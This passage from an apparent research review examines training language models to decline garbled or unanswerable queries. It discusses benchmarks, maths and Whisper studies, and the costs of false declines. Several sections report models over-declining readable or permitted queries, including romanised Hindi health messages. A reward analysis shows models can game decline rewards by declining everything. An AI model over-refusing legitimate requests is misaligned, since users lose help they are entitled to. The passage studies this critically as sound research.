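The model remained almost as cautious in the new format, although the subject was still medicine. But with *L* = 5, it answered only 6.3% of all MedMCQA questions correctly, compared with 50.1% without a penalty. Some of those lost right answers had been lucky guesses, but the rest must have included many false declines. With *L* = 10, the model answered fewer than 1% of questions because it could not reach the required 91% accuracy on any larger group.

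### Maths problems with no answer

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained models on unanswerable questions. They first showed that ordinary reinforcement learning on maths makes models decline less often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before this training and 8% after it.

To reverse this, they had OpenAI's o3-mini alter problems from mathematics competitions in one of five ways: deleting a necessary fact, making a fact vague, adding an impossible condition, asking about something not in the problem, or removing the question. Removing the question comes closest to truncation. For example, "Five positive consecutive integers starting with *a* have average *b*" is readable but contains no question. The results don't separate the five kinds of alteration.

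Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged that 87% of o3-mini's alterations had worked, though the problems were hard enough that they often disagreed. The "decline" labels on the other 13% were therefore doubtful or wrong. The first premise raises the same difficulty for damaged text.

The altered problems replaced 10% of the training set, and every problem came with an instruction to write "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. A right answer to an intact problem scored 1, as did "I don't know" to an altered one. Any other response scored 0. The table shows results for three models, in percentages, with ordinary training before the arrow and the 10% mixture after it.

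| Model | Altered problems declined | Human-written unanswerable maths declined | Unanswerable factual questions declined | Accuracy, MATH-500 | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 73 | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 70 → 70 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 → 90 | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 72 → 72 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 → 75 | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 43 → 40 | 15 → 12 |

The gain on human-written maths is good evidence that the models learned more than o3-mini's phrasing habits. Accuracy on answerable maths fell only slightly on most test sets. The 7-point drop on AMC 2023 looks larger, but that set has only 40 problems, so the drop is about three problems.

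The results on factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?" are the most striking, because the training contained only maths. But the 99% score is weak evidence for the third premise, because all the factual questions tested were unanswerable and all the answerable ones were mathematical. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything that wasn't a maths problem would score 100%. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge, but without results for answerable factual questions, we can't tell whether they did or just learned to decline anything outside maths.

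The reward also makes false declines more likely on hard problems. Suppose the model assigns probability *q* to a problem being unanswerable, and would solve it with probability *p* if it were answerable. The expected reward is (1 − *q*)*p* for answering and *q* for declining. Declining therefore has the higher expected reward once *q* exceeds 47% on an easy problem where *p* is 0.9, but only 20% on a hard one where *p* is 0.25.

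The share of altered problems in the training set matters for the same reason. If half the set is unanswerable, a model can earn an average of 0.5 per problem by declining everything, the same as it would earn by solving every answerable problem and never declining. In line with this, raising the share to 50% cut Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable maths from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%. At a 1% share, the models hardly declined more than before, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, needed 30% to learn to decline.

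### Questions a robot's memory cannot answer

*SEMANTIC FLIP* leaves the main model unchanged and trains a small classifier, or gate, on the main model's internal representation of a question and a video. The robot declines if the gate's score is above 0.5. The main model in these experiments is Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The training examples are answerable questions about videos, made unanswerable in one of two ways. In the first, a language model rewrites the question by making a reference vague, adding a false premise or asking about a matter of taste. The model is prompted to keep the question natural and grammatical. In the second, the question stays the same, but a program erases the relevant object from every frame and fills the gap with plausible background.

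One test used 190 answerable and 190 unanswerable questions about indoor scenes. The other used campus videos and had 135 questions of each kind, in which the robot had to say where things were. The unanswerable campus questions were about objects that never appeared, such as a printer, or properties that a camera can't record, such as temperature. Each test had its own gate. The campus gate was trained on three videos and tested on three new ones. The table shows percentages.

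| Test | Method | Unanswerable questions declined | False declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor | Best prompt, 32B model | 89.5 | 75.8 |
| Indoor | Gate, both alterations | 81.6 | 47.9 |
| Campus | Best prompt | 96.3 | 20.7 |
| Campus | Gate, rewritten questions only | 93.6 | 3.6 |
| Campus | Gate, erased objects only | 63.9 | 19.1 |
| Campus | Gate, both alterations | 94.7 | 3.4 |

The gate worked very well on the campus videos. Indoors, it rejected almost half of the questions the robot could have answered, which few owners would tolerate, but the best prompt did worse.

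The indoor test also included two kinds of unanswerable question that were deliberately left out of the rewriting. The gate declined 89% of the questions about information the video doesn't contain, and 68% of the requests beyond the robot's abilities. The paper takes this as a sign that the gate learned a general signal. But the gate also declined 48% of the answerable questions. Compared with that, 89% is a clear success and 68% a modest one, each based on fewer than 40 questions.

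The gate trained only on erased objects is more informative about transfer than its score suggests. Its training questions were the same whether the object was there or not, so it couldn't learn to decline based on wording. Any traces of the erasing program it learned to spot couldn't have helped on the test videos, which were intact. It still declined 64% of the unanswerable questions, against 19% of the answerable ones, so training on erased objects must have taught it something about whether a video contains the information needed to answer a question.

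Erasing an object is only loosely similar to garbling text, though, because it removes one fact and leaves everything else clear. In another experiment, the program filled the gap with random noise instead of background. Overall performance hardly changed, but the training set also included the rewritten questions, which had most of the effect, so the result is weak evidence about noise.

### Altering the source text

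A railway assistant may have to answer from documents that contradict each other or omit something, such as a timetable and a page of notices. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested more than 30 models and variants on this kind of problem. They used language models to alter 200 answerable questions and their passages with 176 strategies, which fall into six groups: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, false premises, the wrong level of detail, and requests for an opinion when the passage gives only facts.

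Each group has three intensities. At the lowest, the text is slightly unclear but a competent reader can still answer, so declining counts as a false decline. At the other two, the model should decline and give the right reason. Four language models had to approve every altered example. A human expert then accepted 93% of a sample from the single-passage test and 88% of one from the multi-document test.

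Claude 4 Sonnet did best with single passages, declining for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases where it should have declined. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 did best, at 47.4%. These figures understate how often the models noticed a problem, because a model that declined for the wrong reason got no credit. Models often said that information was missing when the fault was something else.

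On the single-passage test, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it also declined more than 60% of those it should have answered. Models with fewer misses generally had more false declines (correlation −0.78). Giving Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning improved its score by less than one point. These models are at least a generation old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

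Muhamed and colleagues describe declining as a trainable skill, but they didn't train a model on their altered examples. Their evidence is a comparison of two versions of OLMo-2, a family of openly published models. One had only supervised fine-tuning, while the other also had preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two replies to the same prompt. Preference training improved the score at every model size, by a factor of 3.4 for the 7-billion-parameter model, but the largest model still scored only 19.3%. General training therefore affects how often a model declines correctly, but this comparison doesn't show whether artificial examples would teach the skill.

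They also warn that a developer who trained on their alterations might score high by overfitting to the patterns of the strategies, and they acknowledge that artificial faults may miss some of the messiness of real documents. Both concerns apply equally to damaged queries and correspond to the second and fourth premises.

### Saying what is missing

When a user forgets to give a dog's weight, a reply that says the weight is missing is more useful than "I don't know." *Abstain-R1* (2026) adds a reward for this kind of explanation. It trains a model with 3 billion parameters to decline and then explain correctly what information is missing, and the scoring program checks both parts. The paper reports better declining and clarification on three test sets, with performance on answerable questions largely preserved. It also concludes that useful clarification doesn't simply appear as models get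 larger.

The method is for questions that are "semantically clear" but can't be resolved from the information given, so it excludes garbled text. It would still suit some artificially damaged queries, because the program that damages them has a record of what it removed. If the program deletes "to Leeds" from "When does the last train to Leeds leave?", a scoring program can check whether the reply asks for the destination. But when only "When does the" is left, the reply can't name a single missing fact, and it's best to ask the user to type the question again.

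### Missing information and unintelligible text

All of these training experiments used readable questions. They show that artificial examples can teach a model to decline questions that have no answer, including some kinds absent from training, but a model trained this way may not decline garbled text. Models often repair damaged text before they answer it, and about half of Qwen3-30B's repairs were faulty in the letter-shuffling test by Zhuo and colleagues. A model trained to detect missing facts might check its own faulty repair, find nothing missing, and solve the wrong problem.

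The third premise requires transfer in the opposite direction, from unintelligible text to missing facts. The image classifiers trained on corrupted pictures became worse at rejecting the unfamiliar pictures that most resembled their training data. This precedent is discouraging because a readable question that lacks a crucial number resembles an answerable question even more closely than those pictures resembled the training data.

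The type of damage probably matters a lot. Shuffling and respelling remove no facts, so they give a model no practice in noticing when one is missing. Deletion and truncation often remove a fact and leave the rest clear, as in "When does the last train leave?" A developer who includes lightly truncated queries and labels them correctly is already training the model on missing information. If the model then handles the prednisone question well, that would be due more to those examples than to transfer from gibberish.

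A developer could check this by training one copy of a chat model on queries with heavily shuffled letters and another on queries with deleted words. Both copies and the original model would then answer pairs of uncorrupted questions on other subjects, such as the prednisone question with and without the dog's weight. The score should be the share of pairs in which the model answers the complete question and declines the incomplete one, because a model that had only become more likely to decline would tend to decline both and fail the pair.

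## How artificial noise compares with the errors people and machines make

The fourth premise is that artificial garbled input is similar enough to the real kind for the training to carry over. Experiments on translation and question answering suggest that artificial errors prepare a model for real ones when they resemble the mistakes people or machines make, but hardly help otherwise. However, these experiments tested whether models could answer correctly despite errors, not whether they declined garbled input.

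### Where real errors come from

Natural noise, meaning errors that arise in use, usually follows a pattern that reflects its cause. A typist hits a neighbouring key, leaves out a letter or spells a word as it sounds. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, examined about 40 real misspellings in German and attributed 34% to pronunciation and 32% to missing letters. One writer wrote "zieht" (pulls) instead of "sieht" (sees). Both are ordinary German words, so only the rest of the sentence reveals the mistake. Autocorrect can also cause this kind of error by replacing a misspelt word with a correctly spelled but wrong one.

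A passenger typing "last train to Leeds" with the keyboard set to Russian might send "дфые екфшт ещ Дуувы". Few people could read this, but a program could convert it back perfectly because each Latin letter always becomes the same Cyrillic one. Replacing letters with ones from another script that look or sound similar produces quite different strings. Someone who presses Enter too soon might send "When does the last tr". Truncation imitates this error well, though the rest of a real message may arrive in the next one. Someone who pastes the wrong text might send "Coach B, seat 41, non-refundable", which contains no request even though every word is intact. Shuffling or masking a question doesn't produce a message like that.

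Speech recognition can garble a question slightly or completely. For *NoiseQA* (2021), Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues recorded people reading questions aloud and ran the recordings through several recognisers. One question was "How many Panthers defense players were selected for the Pro Bowl?" Google's recogniser turned "Panthers" into "Santa's", which left most of the question readable. ESPnet, an open-source system, produced "how many pantols the tent places were slected for the probol".

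Real damage also tends to cluster in some texts and leave others intact. When Ravichander and colleagues had three people retype questions without seeing their own typing, 48% of the questions had no errors and 26% differed from the original by at least two characters. A program that damages each word with a probability of 25% would leave only 3% of twelve-word queries intact. Scanned text is even more uneven. In the 91 nineteenth-century periodical articles that *Scrambled text* (Bourne, 2024) used as a test set, the median error rate was 6% of characters in the better-scanned half and 61% in the worse half.

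None of the studies cited here measures how often messages in WildChat or another public chat log are unintelligible, or what makes them so. NoiseQA allows a rough estimate for speech. In it, Ravichander and colleagues tested BERT on 1,190 questions that people had read aloud and Google's recogniser had transcribed. Exactly right answers fell from 73% with the original wording to 53% with the transcripts. The researchers then checked 50 questions that BERT had answered correctly only in the original wording, and judged 28% of the transcripts completely meaningless. If those 50 were typical, at least 5% or 6% of the spoken questions became meaningless, though better recognisers have probably reduced that since.

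### One query, misheard and shuffled

Suppose a passenger says to the railway assistant, "What time does the last train to Leeds leave tonight?" The table compares two invented but plausible recognition errors with a random shuffle of the words.

| Version | Text | Original words kept | Can a reader tell what the passenger wants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly misheard | what time does the fast train to Leeds leave tonight | 9 of 10 | No, it reads as a different question |
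| Badly misheard | what I'm dusty last rain till eat sleeve tonight | 3 of 10 | No |
| Shuffled | train leave the What Leeds tonight last to does time | 10 of 10 | Probably |

The shuffled version looks like nonsense but still mentions a train, Leeds, tonight and a time. The badly misheard version has lost the train and the destination. Its words are all common, and some fit the words around them, because speech recognisers tend to produce likely sequences of words.

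A model trained to decline shuffled queries might flag "till eat sleeve" as an odd sequence. But it might instead have learned to detect familiar railway words in the wrong order, which would not help here. Random replacement is closer to this kind of error, since it also puts unrelated words in place of the right ones. However, Gupta and colleagues found that a classifier trained on shuffled text often misses random replacement.

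No amount of training on damaged text would help with "fast train". The query is fluent, on topic and answerable, so the assistant should answer it. The passenger would notice the mistake only if the assistant repeated the question in its reply.

Translation software can also swap the roles in a question. In one NoiseQA example, a question about which earlier market the Grainger Market had replaced became, after translation from Hindi, a question about which earlier market had replaced it. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 questions that BERT answered correctly in English but not after translation from Hindi. About 10% had swapped roles, and 12% were ungrammatical or meaningless.

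### Artificial and real misspellings in translation

Belinkov and Bisk made the most direct comparison of artificial and natural noise, using small translation models that are now outdated. The models translated TED talks into English from French, German and Czech. Belinkov and Bisk scored the translations with BLEU, which measures, from 0 to 100, how closely a translation's words and short phrases match a human translation.

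To get natural noise, Belinkov and Bisk collected real misspellings from Wikipedia edits and learners' essays. They replaced each word with a misspelling whenever they had one, which changed about 41% of the words in the French test. For artificial noise, they used programs that swapped two adjacent letters, shuffled the inner letters, shuffled all the letters or replaced one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. The table shows BLEU scores for French.

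| Training text | Clean test | All letters shuffled | Keyboard errors | Real misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| All letters shuffled | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard errors | 38.5 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Both artificial kinds | 39.2 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 18.7 |
| Real misspellings | 28.8 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Both artificial kinds and real misspellings | 37.0 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

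Training on both kinds of artificial noise made the model good at handling both, but raised its score on real misspellings by only 1.3 points. Training on real misspellings doubled that score to 36.0, but lowered the score on clean text by nearly 14 points. The 36.0 probably overstates how well the model handles unfamiliar misspellings. The misspellings came from a look-up table, so some appeared in both training and the test, and the model could have memorised them.

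Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, got a much better result with the same talks and mostly the same sources of real errors. Their program left 60% of words unchanged. In each remaining word, it deleted, inserted or substituted one letter, or swapped two adjacent letters. It introduced new errors on every pass through the training data.

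| Source language | Words misspelt in the test | BLEU, clean training | BLEU, artificial noise | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 39% | 12.5 | 23.3 | 50% |
| French | 54% | 11.5 | 19.4 | 28% |
| Czech | 25% | 16.6 | 18.9 | 21% |

Scores on clean text changed by less than one point. With 2.4% of German words misspelt, a rate more like ordinary typing, the gain was only 0.2 points, because the misspellings had lowered the score only slightly.

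The choice of edits seems to explain much of the difference between the two studies. When Karpukhin and colleagues removed deletion from the mixture, the German score fell from 23.3 to 15.0, but removing swaps hardly changed it. Belinkov and Bisk never deleted or inserted letters in their artificial noise, although missing letters accounted for about a third of the German errors they examined. The studies also used different networks and corrupted different shares of the words, which may explain some of the difference.

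The method had no clear effect on translations of Reddit posts. BLEU fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. According to Karpukhin and colleagues, such posts are unusual mainly because of slang, new names, emoticons and abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique", and random edits to letters don't produce any of these.

Random edits are still a common way to imitate typing errors. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) deletes, swaps, inserts or substitutes a single character in about 10% of words. These edits include those that Karpukhin and colleagues found useful, but not misspellings that follow pronunciation or mistakes that produce another real word.

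### Spoken questions and new photographs

Ravichander and colleagues trained BERT on about 90,000 clean questions and artificially damaged copies of them. Each question comes with a passage that contains the answer. To imitate speech errors, they had one program read the questions aloud and a speech recogniser transcribe the audio, which is closer to real use than random edits are. The scores below are F1, which here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

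| Test questions | Clean training | With artificial noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.7 | 83.9 |
| Read aloud by people | 67.1 | 75.9 |
| Retyped by people | 81.8 | 82.4 |
| Translated from German | 80.0 | 80.8 |

Noise training gained 8.8 points on human speech, but much of what BERT learned may have been how to handle a missing question mark. Speech recognisers leave out punctuation, and adding a question mark to the end of each transcript gained 6.5 points without any noise training. The 8.8-point gain may therefore be weaker evidence for the fourth premise than it seems. On retyped questions, a spellchecker gained 1.4 points and noise training gained 0.6.

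Vision researchers have compared artificial and natural changes on a larger scale. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models under 213 conditions. A model that is better on the standard test is usually better on new photographs too, so they measured

effective robustness = accuracy on the new images − accuracy expected from the standard test.

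If models that score 80% on the standard test usually score 68% on a new set of photographs, a model that scores 80% and 71% has an effective robustness of 3 points. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between effective robustness to artificial corruptions and effective robustness to ImageNetV2, a fresh set of photographs collected in the same way as the standard test. They concluded that robustness to artificial changes often transferred little or not at all to natural ones. Exceptions included a combination of artificial image changes that raised accuracy on paintings, sculptures and similar renditions to 11 points above expectation.

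ImageNetV2 contains new, undamaged photographs of familiar objects, which are more like readable queries in unfamiliar words than garbled ones. The low correlation is therefore only weak evidence about garbled text.

All four studies measured whether models answered correctly, but declining is a different task. A model has to recover the words to answer a misspelt question, whereas it only has to detect that it can't recover them to decline a garbled one. Declining could therefore carry over from artificial errors to real ones even where answering doesn't. Success at answering also doesn't guarantee success at declining, because a model that learns to read through errors gets no practice in declining. Still, the translation results show that a model can learn to handle artificial errors almost perfectly while barely improving on real ones, so a high score on artificially damaged queries may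 not hold for real ones, whichever task the model has learned.

### Damage learned from scanned newspapers

A developer can use real examples to estimate which errors to imitate. Bourne aligned scanned newspaper text with correct transcriptions and counted how often each character was preserved, deleted, replaced or followed by an extra character. A program then introduced errors into clean text with the same probabilities.

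The developer can change the overall amount of damage by setting the chance that a character survives and rescaling the other outcomes. Suppose the scans preserve "e" 90% of the time, turn it into "c" 6% of the time and lose it 4% of the time. To damage 20% of characters, the program multiplies the last two figures by

(1 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.90) = 2,

so "e" becomes "c" 12% of the time and disappears 8% of the time. At about this rate, "We may say most aptly that the Analytical Engine" became "We may san mest puly thab thee Analyticel Engrte".

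Bourne had GPT-4o write imitation nineteenth-century articles, damaged them in this way, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to restore the originals. On real scans, the model reduced the character error rate from 17% to 12%, doing better overall than versions trained on smaller sets of real errors. But on the badly scanned half, it came third, and a model trained on real scans came first.

Bourne suggests that the corruption program may be too simple to imitate heavy damage. It treats every character independently, whereas faint print can spoil a whole line. This weakness matters more for teaching models to decline garbled input than for teaching them to correct it, since a query usually becomes unanswerable only when it is heavily damaged.

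Bourne's experiment doesn't settle whether learned errors are better than uniformly random ones, because both versions it compared used the learned probabilities. The "uniform" version spread the errors evenly, while the "non-uniform" version, which worked better, concentrated them in fewer words. This is evidence that clustering matters, but programs that insert random errors could cluster them too.

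A railway company could apply the same method to its own log. It would need pairs of garbled and correct queries, which passengers sometimes supply by sending a garbled message and then retyping it.

### Speech recognisers that should write nothing

Speech recognition is the closest existing case of a model learning to decline. When a recording contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty, but Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, often invents words. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper on 301,317 recordings without speech, and it produced words for 40.3% of them. About 35% of the invented transcripts were "thank you" or "thanks for watching", phrases the paper attributes largely to Whisper's training on video transcripts.

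Some estimates are much higher. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) found that 99.97% of 8,732 recordings of city sounds led to invented text, but they counted any output, whereas Barański and colleagues ignored transcripts that contained only punctuation.

Wang and colleagues trained Whisper on 105 hours of noise and music paired with empty transcripts. When they adjusted the whole decoder, the part that writes the text, invented transcripts fell to 0.01%, but the word error rate on clear speech rose from 2.1% to 100%. They then adjusted only three of the 20 attention heads in each decoder layer. Attention heads control which earlier words influence the next one, and switching off these three had already removed most of the invented text. After this narrower training, Whisper invented text for 15.5% of the recordings, and its word error rate hardly changed.

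This is good evidence that a model can learn to write nothing and continue to do so on a new collection of sounds. It is weaker evidence about artificial corruption, because most of the training audio was real recorded sound. The equivalent for text would be training on real garbled queries.

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) compares 33 pairs of Whisper models. Both models in each pair were trained on some ordinary speech, and on noise, music and near-silence with empty transcripts. One of the two was also trained on synthesised speech of phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching", with the phrase itself as the correct transcript.

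The extra speech reduced invented words on real recordings in 31 pairs and improved the recognition of spoken phrases in 32. The table gives percentages for two of the pairs, which differ in how much of the model the training could change.

| Model | Invented words, real recordings without speech | Spoken phrases recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 99.9 | 69.8 |
| Smaller change, without the phrases | 97.9 | 58.5 |
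| Smaller change, with the phrases | 61.1 | 81.0 |
| Larger change, without the phrases | 15.0 | 51.1 |
| Larger change, with the phrases | 47.8 | 82.7 |

The model with the fewest invented words in the table also missed almost half of the spoken phrases. Training on empty transcripts had made it less likely to write anything, whether or not anyone was speaking. The other models, which also trained on the phrases, seem to have learned to use the sound to decide whether to write. But adding the phrases also cut the share of empty transcripts in the training data from 77% to 47%, so adding the same amount of ordinary speech might have worked as well.

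A developer who tested the model in the last row only on constructed clips would have thought it had almost stopped inventing words. It invented words for only one of 42 constructed clips of near-silence, but for nearly half of the 4,421 real recordings. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since most of the real recordings were included because Whisper had invented text for them.

Filtering data can also hide the problem. Zolkepli found failures in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, which come from YouTube with their background noise. The rate was 0.41% in GigaSpeech, which uses podcasts and YouTube but keeps only the parts with speech. Removing invalid messages from a chat log can hide the problem in the same way.

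### The missing test on real garbled queries

None of the studies cited here trains a model to decline artificially damaged text and then tests it on garbled queries from a real log. This test would be fairly simple to design but tedious to run.

The developer would start with a random sample of messages. If one message in 500 were garbled, people would have to read 100,000 to find about 200. Having a classifier pick out likely candidates would take less work, but the sample would then contain mostly the garbled queries that classifiers already detect. Two people would read each message along with the conversation before it, and write down what they thought the user was asking. A message would count as garbled if neither could tell, or if their answers conflicted. Where the user had retyped the message, the developer could check the readers' guesses against the second attempt.

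The developer would then compare four copies of the same model:

| Copy | Training to decline |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | Queries damaged at random |
| C | Queries damaged with error patterns learned from the log |
| D | 50 of the real garbled queries |

The other 150 garbled queries would form the test. No user's messages should appear in both training and test, because people repeat their own mistakes. The copies would also need the same rate of false declines on readable messages, including misspelt ones, or the copy that declined most often would score best. A measured decline rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the test could detect large differences between the copies but not small ones.

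If B declined most of the real garbled queries, random damage would be good enough, whether because the model had learned to recognise unintelligible text or because the artificial errors resembled the real ones. If C did much better than B, the resemblance would matter, and developers would have a reason to study their logs before writing a corruption program. If D did best with only 50 examples, collecting real garbled queries would be easier to justify. If B did no better than A, the artificial examples would not have helped the model with real ones.

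A smaller test could use the public NoiseQA transcripts. By the rough estimate above, at least 60 of the 1,190 transcripts of human speech are meaningless. People could identify these, and a developer could count how many of them a model declines after training on shuffled or masked questions. The test would cover only one source of errors and one speech recogniser from 2021, but the original questions are available, so nobody would have to guess what the speaker said.

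## Noisy but readable queries and the cost of declining too often

A railway company's model could decline every garbled query and still be a poor assistant if it also turned away passengers who only type badly. The fifth premise is that the model will still answer noisy but readable queries. No study cited here tests this directly on chat models, and much of the evidence comes from researchers who damage text for the opposite purpose, to teach a model to answer despite the damage.

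### One damaged instruction, two possible targets

In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) used instruction tuning, a common kind of supervised fine-tuning, on about 123,000 pairs of instructions and replies from three public datasets. They damaged the instructions with six programs. One deleted function words such as "the" and "of", and the others shuffled, deleted, replaced, inserted or misspelt words at a rate of about 25%. The target replies were unchanged, so when "Translate the sentence into French" became "Translate sentence French", the target was still the translation.

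A developer who wants the model to decline would pair similar text with a request to rephrase. Suppose a training set contains both kinds of example, and the model can't tell them apart. If a share *s* of them have "decline" as the target, and the model declines with probability *p*, its average loss is

−*s* ln *p* − (1 − *s*) ln(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *p* = *s*. With *s* = 0.3, the model learns to give declining a probability of 30% for all of these queries, readable or not. The two aims are compatible only if the developer's labels follow readability and the model can detect the difference.

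The table shows percentage accuracy when every test instruction was damaged. The figure before each arrow is for training on clean instructions, and the figure after it is for training on damaged ones. MMLU tests general knowledge, and BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.9 → 69.2 | 50.6 → 53.8 | 44.6 → 45.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7 → 61.2 | 56.5 → 56.8 | 28.1 → 27.8 |
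| Qwen2.5 72B | 80.5 → 80.6 | 70.8 → 70.8 | 55.0 → 55.9 |

Most of the gains are tiny. The 3.2-point gain on BBH is less impressive than it looks, because Qwen2.5 7B scored 54.9% before any instruction tuning. Damaged test instructions lowered scores by far more than noise training could recover. After training on clean instructions, the same model solved 80.6% of GSM8K problems when the test instructions were clean and 44.6% when they were damaged.

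Training on noisy instructions also did little harm, even when the instructions were close to gibberish. Alajrami and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on one of the datasets with all the words of every instruction shuffled. The model then solved 58.0% of GSM8K problems with clean instructions, compared with 56.0% after training on the original dataset, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. They suggest that the model can infer the task largely from the rest of the input, such as the paragraph to be summarised, which the programs left intact. A passenger's query usually has no accompanying text to infer the task from. It might therefore be right to answer a shuffled sentence in one product and to ask the user to rephrase the same sentence in another.

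### Rewriting a noisy problem before solving it

In *GSM-Noise*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to repair the text first. Their test uses 220 templates for school arithmetic problems. A program fills in names and numbers, then adds irrelevant sentences, grammar errors and stray symbols, and shuffles the sentences. At the highest of five noise levels, 80% of sentences get a grammar error. A typical result is "Ethan wants his craft to be 8 inhces tall_." The numerals stay intact, so nearly all of these problems should be noisy but readable.

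The table gives percentages for solving the problem directly and for rewriting it first. Zhang and colleagues also trained the rewriting step for the smaller models, first on examples from a stronger model and then with a reward for right answers.

| Model | Clean, solved directly | Noisiest, solved directly | Noisiest, rewritten first | Noisiest, trained to rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.0 | 12.5 | 17.7 | 48.4 |
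| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.8 | 56.1 | 62.0 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 88.9 | 81.4 | 83.4 | – |
| GPT-4o | 88.9 | 83.2 | 80.9 | – |
| o3-mini | 87.5 | 85.0 | 85.9 | – |
| QwQ-32B | 84.6 | 85.7 | 86.1 | – |

Better handling of noise can't explain all of Llama 3.2 3B's jump to 48.4%, because the model had solved only 23.0% of the clean problems. Training without the rewriting step took it to 41.4%, so rewriting added about 7 points. Rewriting added about 5 points for Qwen2.5 3B. GPT-4o did slightly worse with rewriting, but the difference is only ten problems out of 440.

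The last two models in the table write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the noise barely affected their performance. If a developer trained models like these to decline such problems, nearly every decline would be false. However, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, an online post about a related test on models from 2026, reports that the models coped with distracting sentences unless these made the question ambiguous. In those cases, it would have been reasonable to ask what the question meant.

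Repairing a garbled instruction works best when the damage leaves the information in place. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) used a program to search for the edits to an instruction that would lower accuracy most. With letter edits such as "Evaluane" for "Evaluate", two older models lost 7.7% of their accuracy on average. When the models first corrected the instruction themselves, the loss fell to 1.6%. When whole words were replaced with near-synonyms, the loss was 17.4%, and self-correction reduced it only to 13.0%, presumably because "Estimating the emotion" doesn't look like a mistake. Self-correction made almost no difference on clean instructions.

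### How rarity multiplies false declines

Readable messages with errors are much more common than garbled ones. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model check 100 English messages of more than 300 words from WildChat, it found grammar errors in 28% of them. If garbled messages are rare, a model that declines even a small share of readable messages can be wrong most of the times it declines.

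Suppose the railway assistant receives 10,000 queries, of which 100 are garbled. It declines 90 of the garbled ones, and 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. Of its 585 declines, only 90, or 15%, are right. In general, if a share *g* of queries is garbled, the model catches a share *r* of those and wrongly declines a share *f* of the rest, then

share of declines that are right = *gr* / (*gr* + (1 − *g*)*f*).

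The table keeps *r* at 90%.

| Garbled share of queries | *f* = 5% | *f* = 1% | *f* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 83% | 98% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 47% |

If the assistant caught all 100 garbled queries in the first example, the share of its declines that were right would rise only from 15% to 17%. Reducing false declines from 5% to 1% instead would raise it to 48%. The BERT model that Al-Negheimish and colleagues trained on shuffled text wrongly rejected about 1.3% of intact sentence pairs. At that rate, with one garbled query in 100 and 90% of them caught, only about 41% of declines would be right. The model would probably do worse on misspelt queries, because those sentence pairs were clean.

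The overall rate also doesn't show which readable queries the model declines. Suppose 2,000 of the 9,900 readable queries contain errors. A model that declined 20% of those and 1.2% of the clean ones would still make about 495 false declines, or 5% overall. But a passenger who often misspells words would have about one in five of their misspelled queries declined.

### Who would bear the false declines

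The clearest measured difference concerns people who write Indian languages in Latin letters. In *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025), models sorted 3,153 real WhatsApp messages to a maternal health service into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages with insufficient information. More than 80% of the Hindi messages were in Latin letters. The table shows the average percentage of each group that four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, labelled "insufficient information".

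| Correct label | English | Native script | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency | 20.2 | 12.8 | 25.2 |
| Emergency | 15.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Insufficient information | 69.2 | 50.8 | 52.4 |

The models gave romanised messages about twice as many false "too vague" labels as they gave messages in native script, but they were hardly any better at spotting the romanised messages that really were too vague. One woman asked "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye" ("What should and shouldn't one do in the eighth month?"). GPT-4o called the message too vague, although its explanation described the question correctly.

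Only 2.4% of all the messages truly lacked information. If that share also holds for the romanised ones, 24 in every 1,000 lack information, and the models catch about 13 of them. The models also label roughly 190 to 250 messages that were clear enough as lacking information, so only about one in 15 to 20 of all the labels they give is right.

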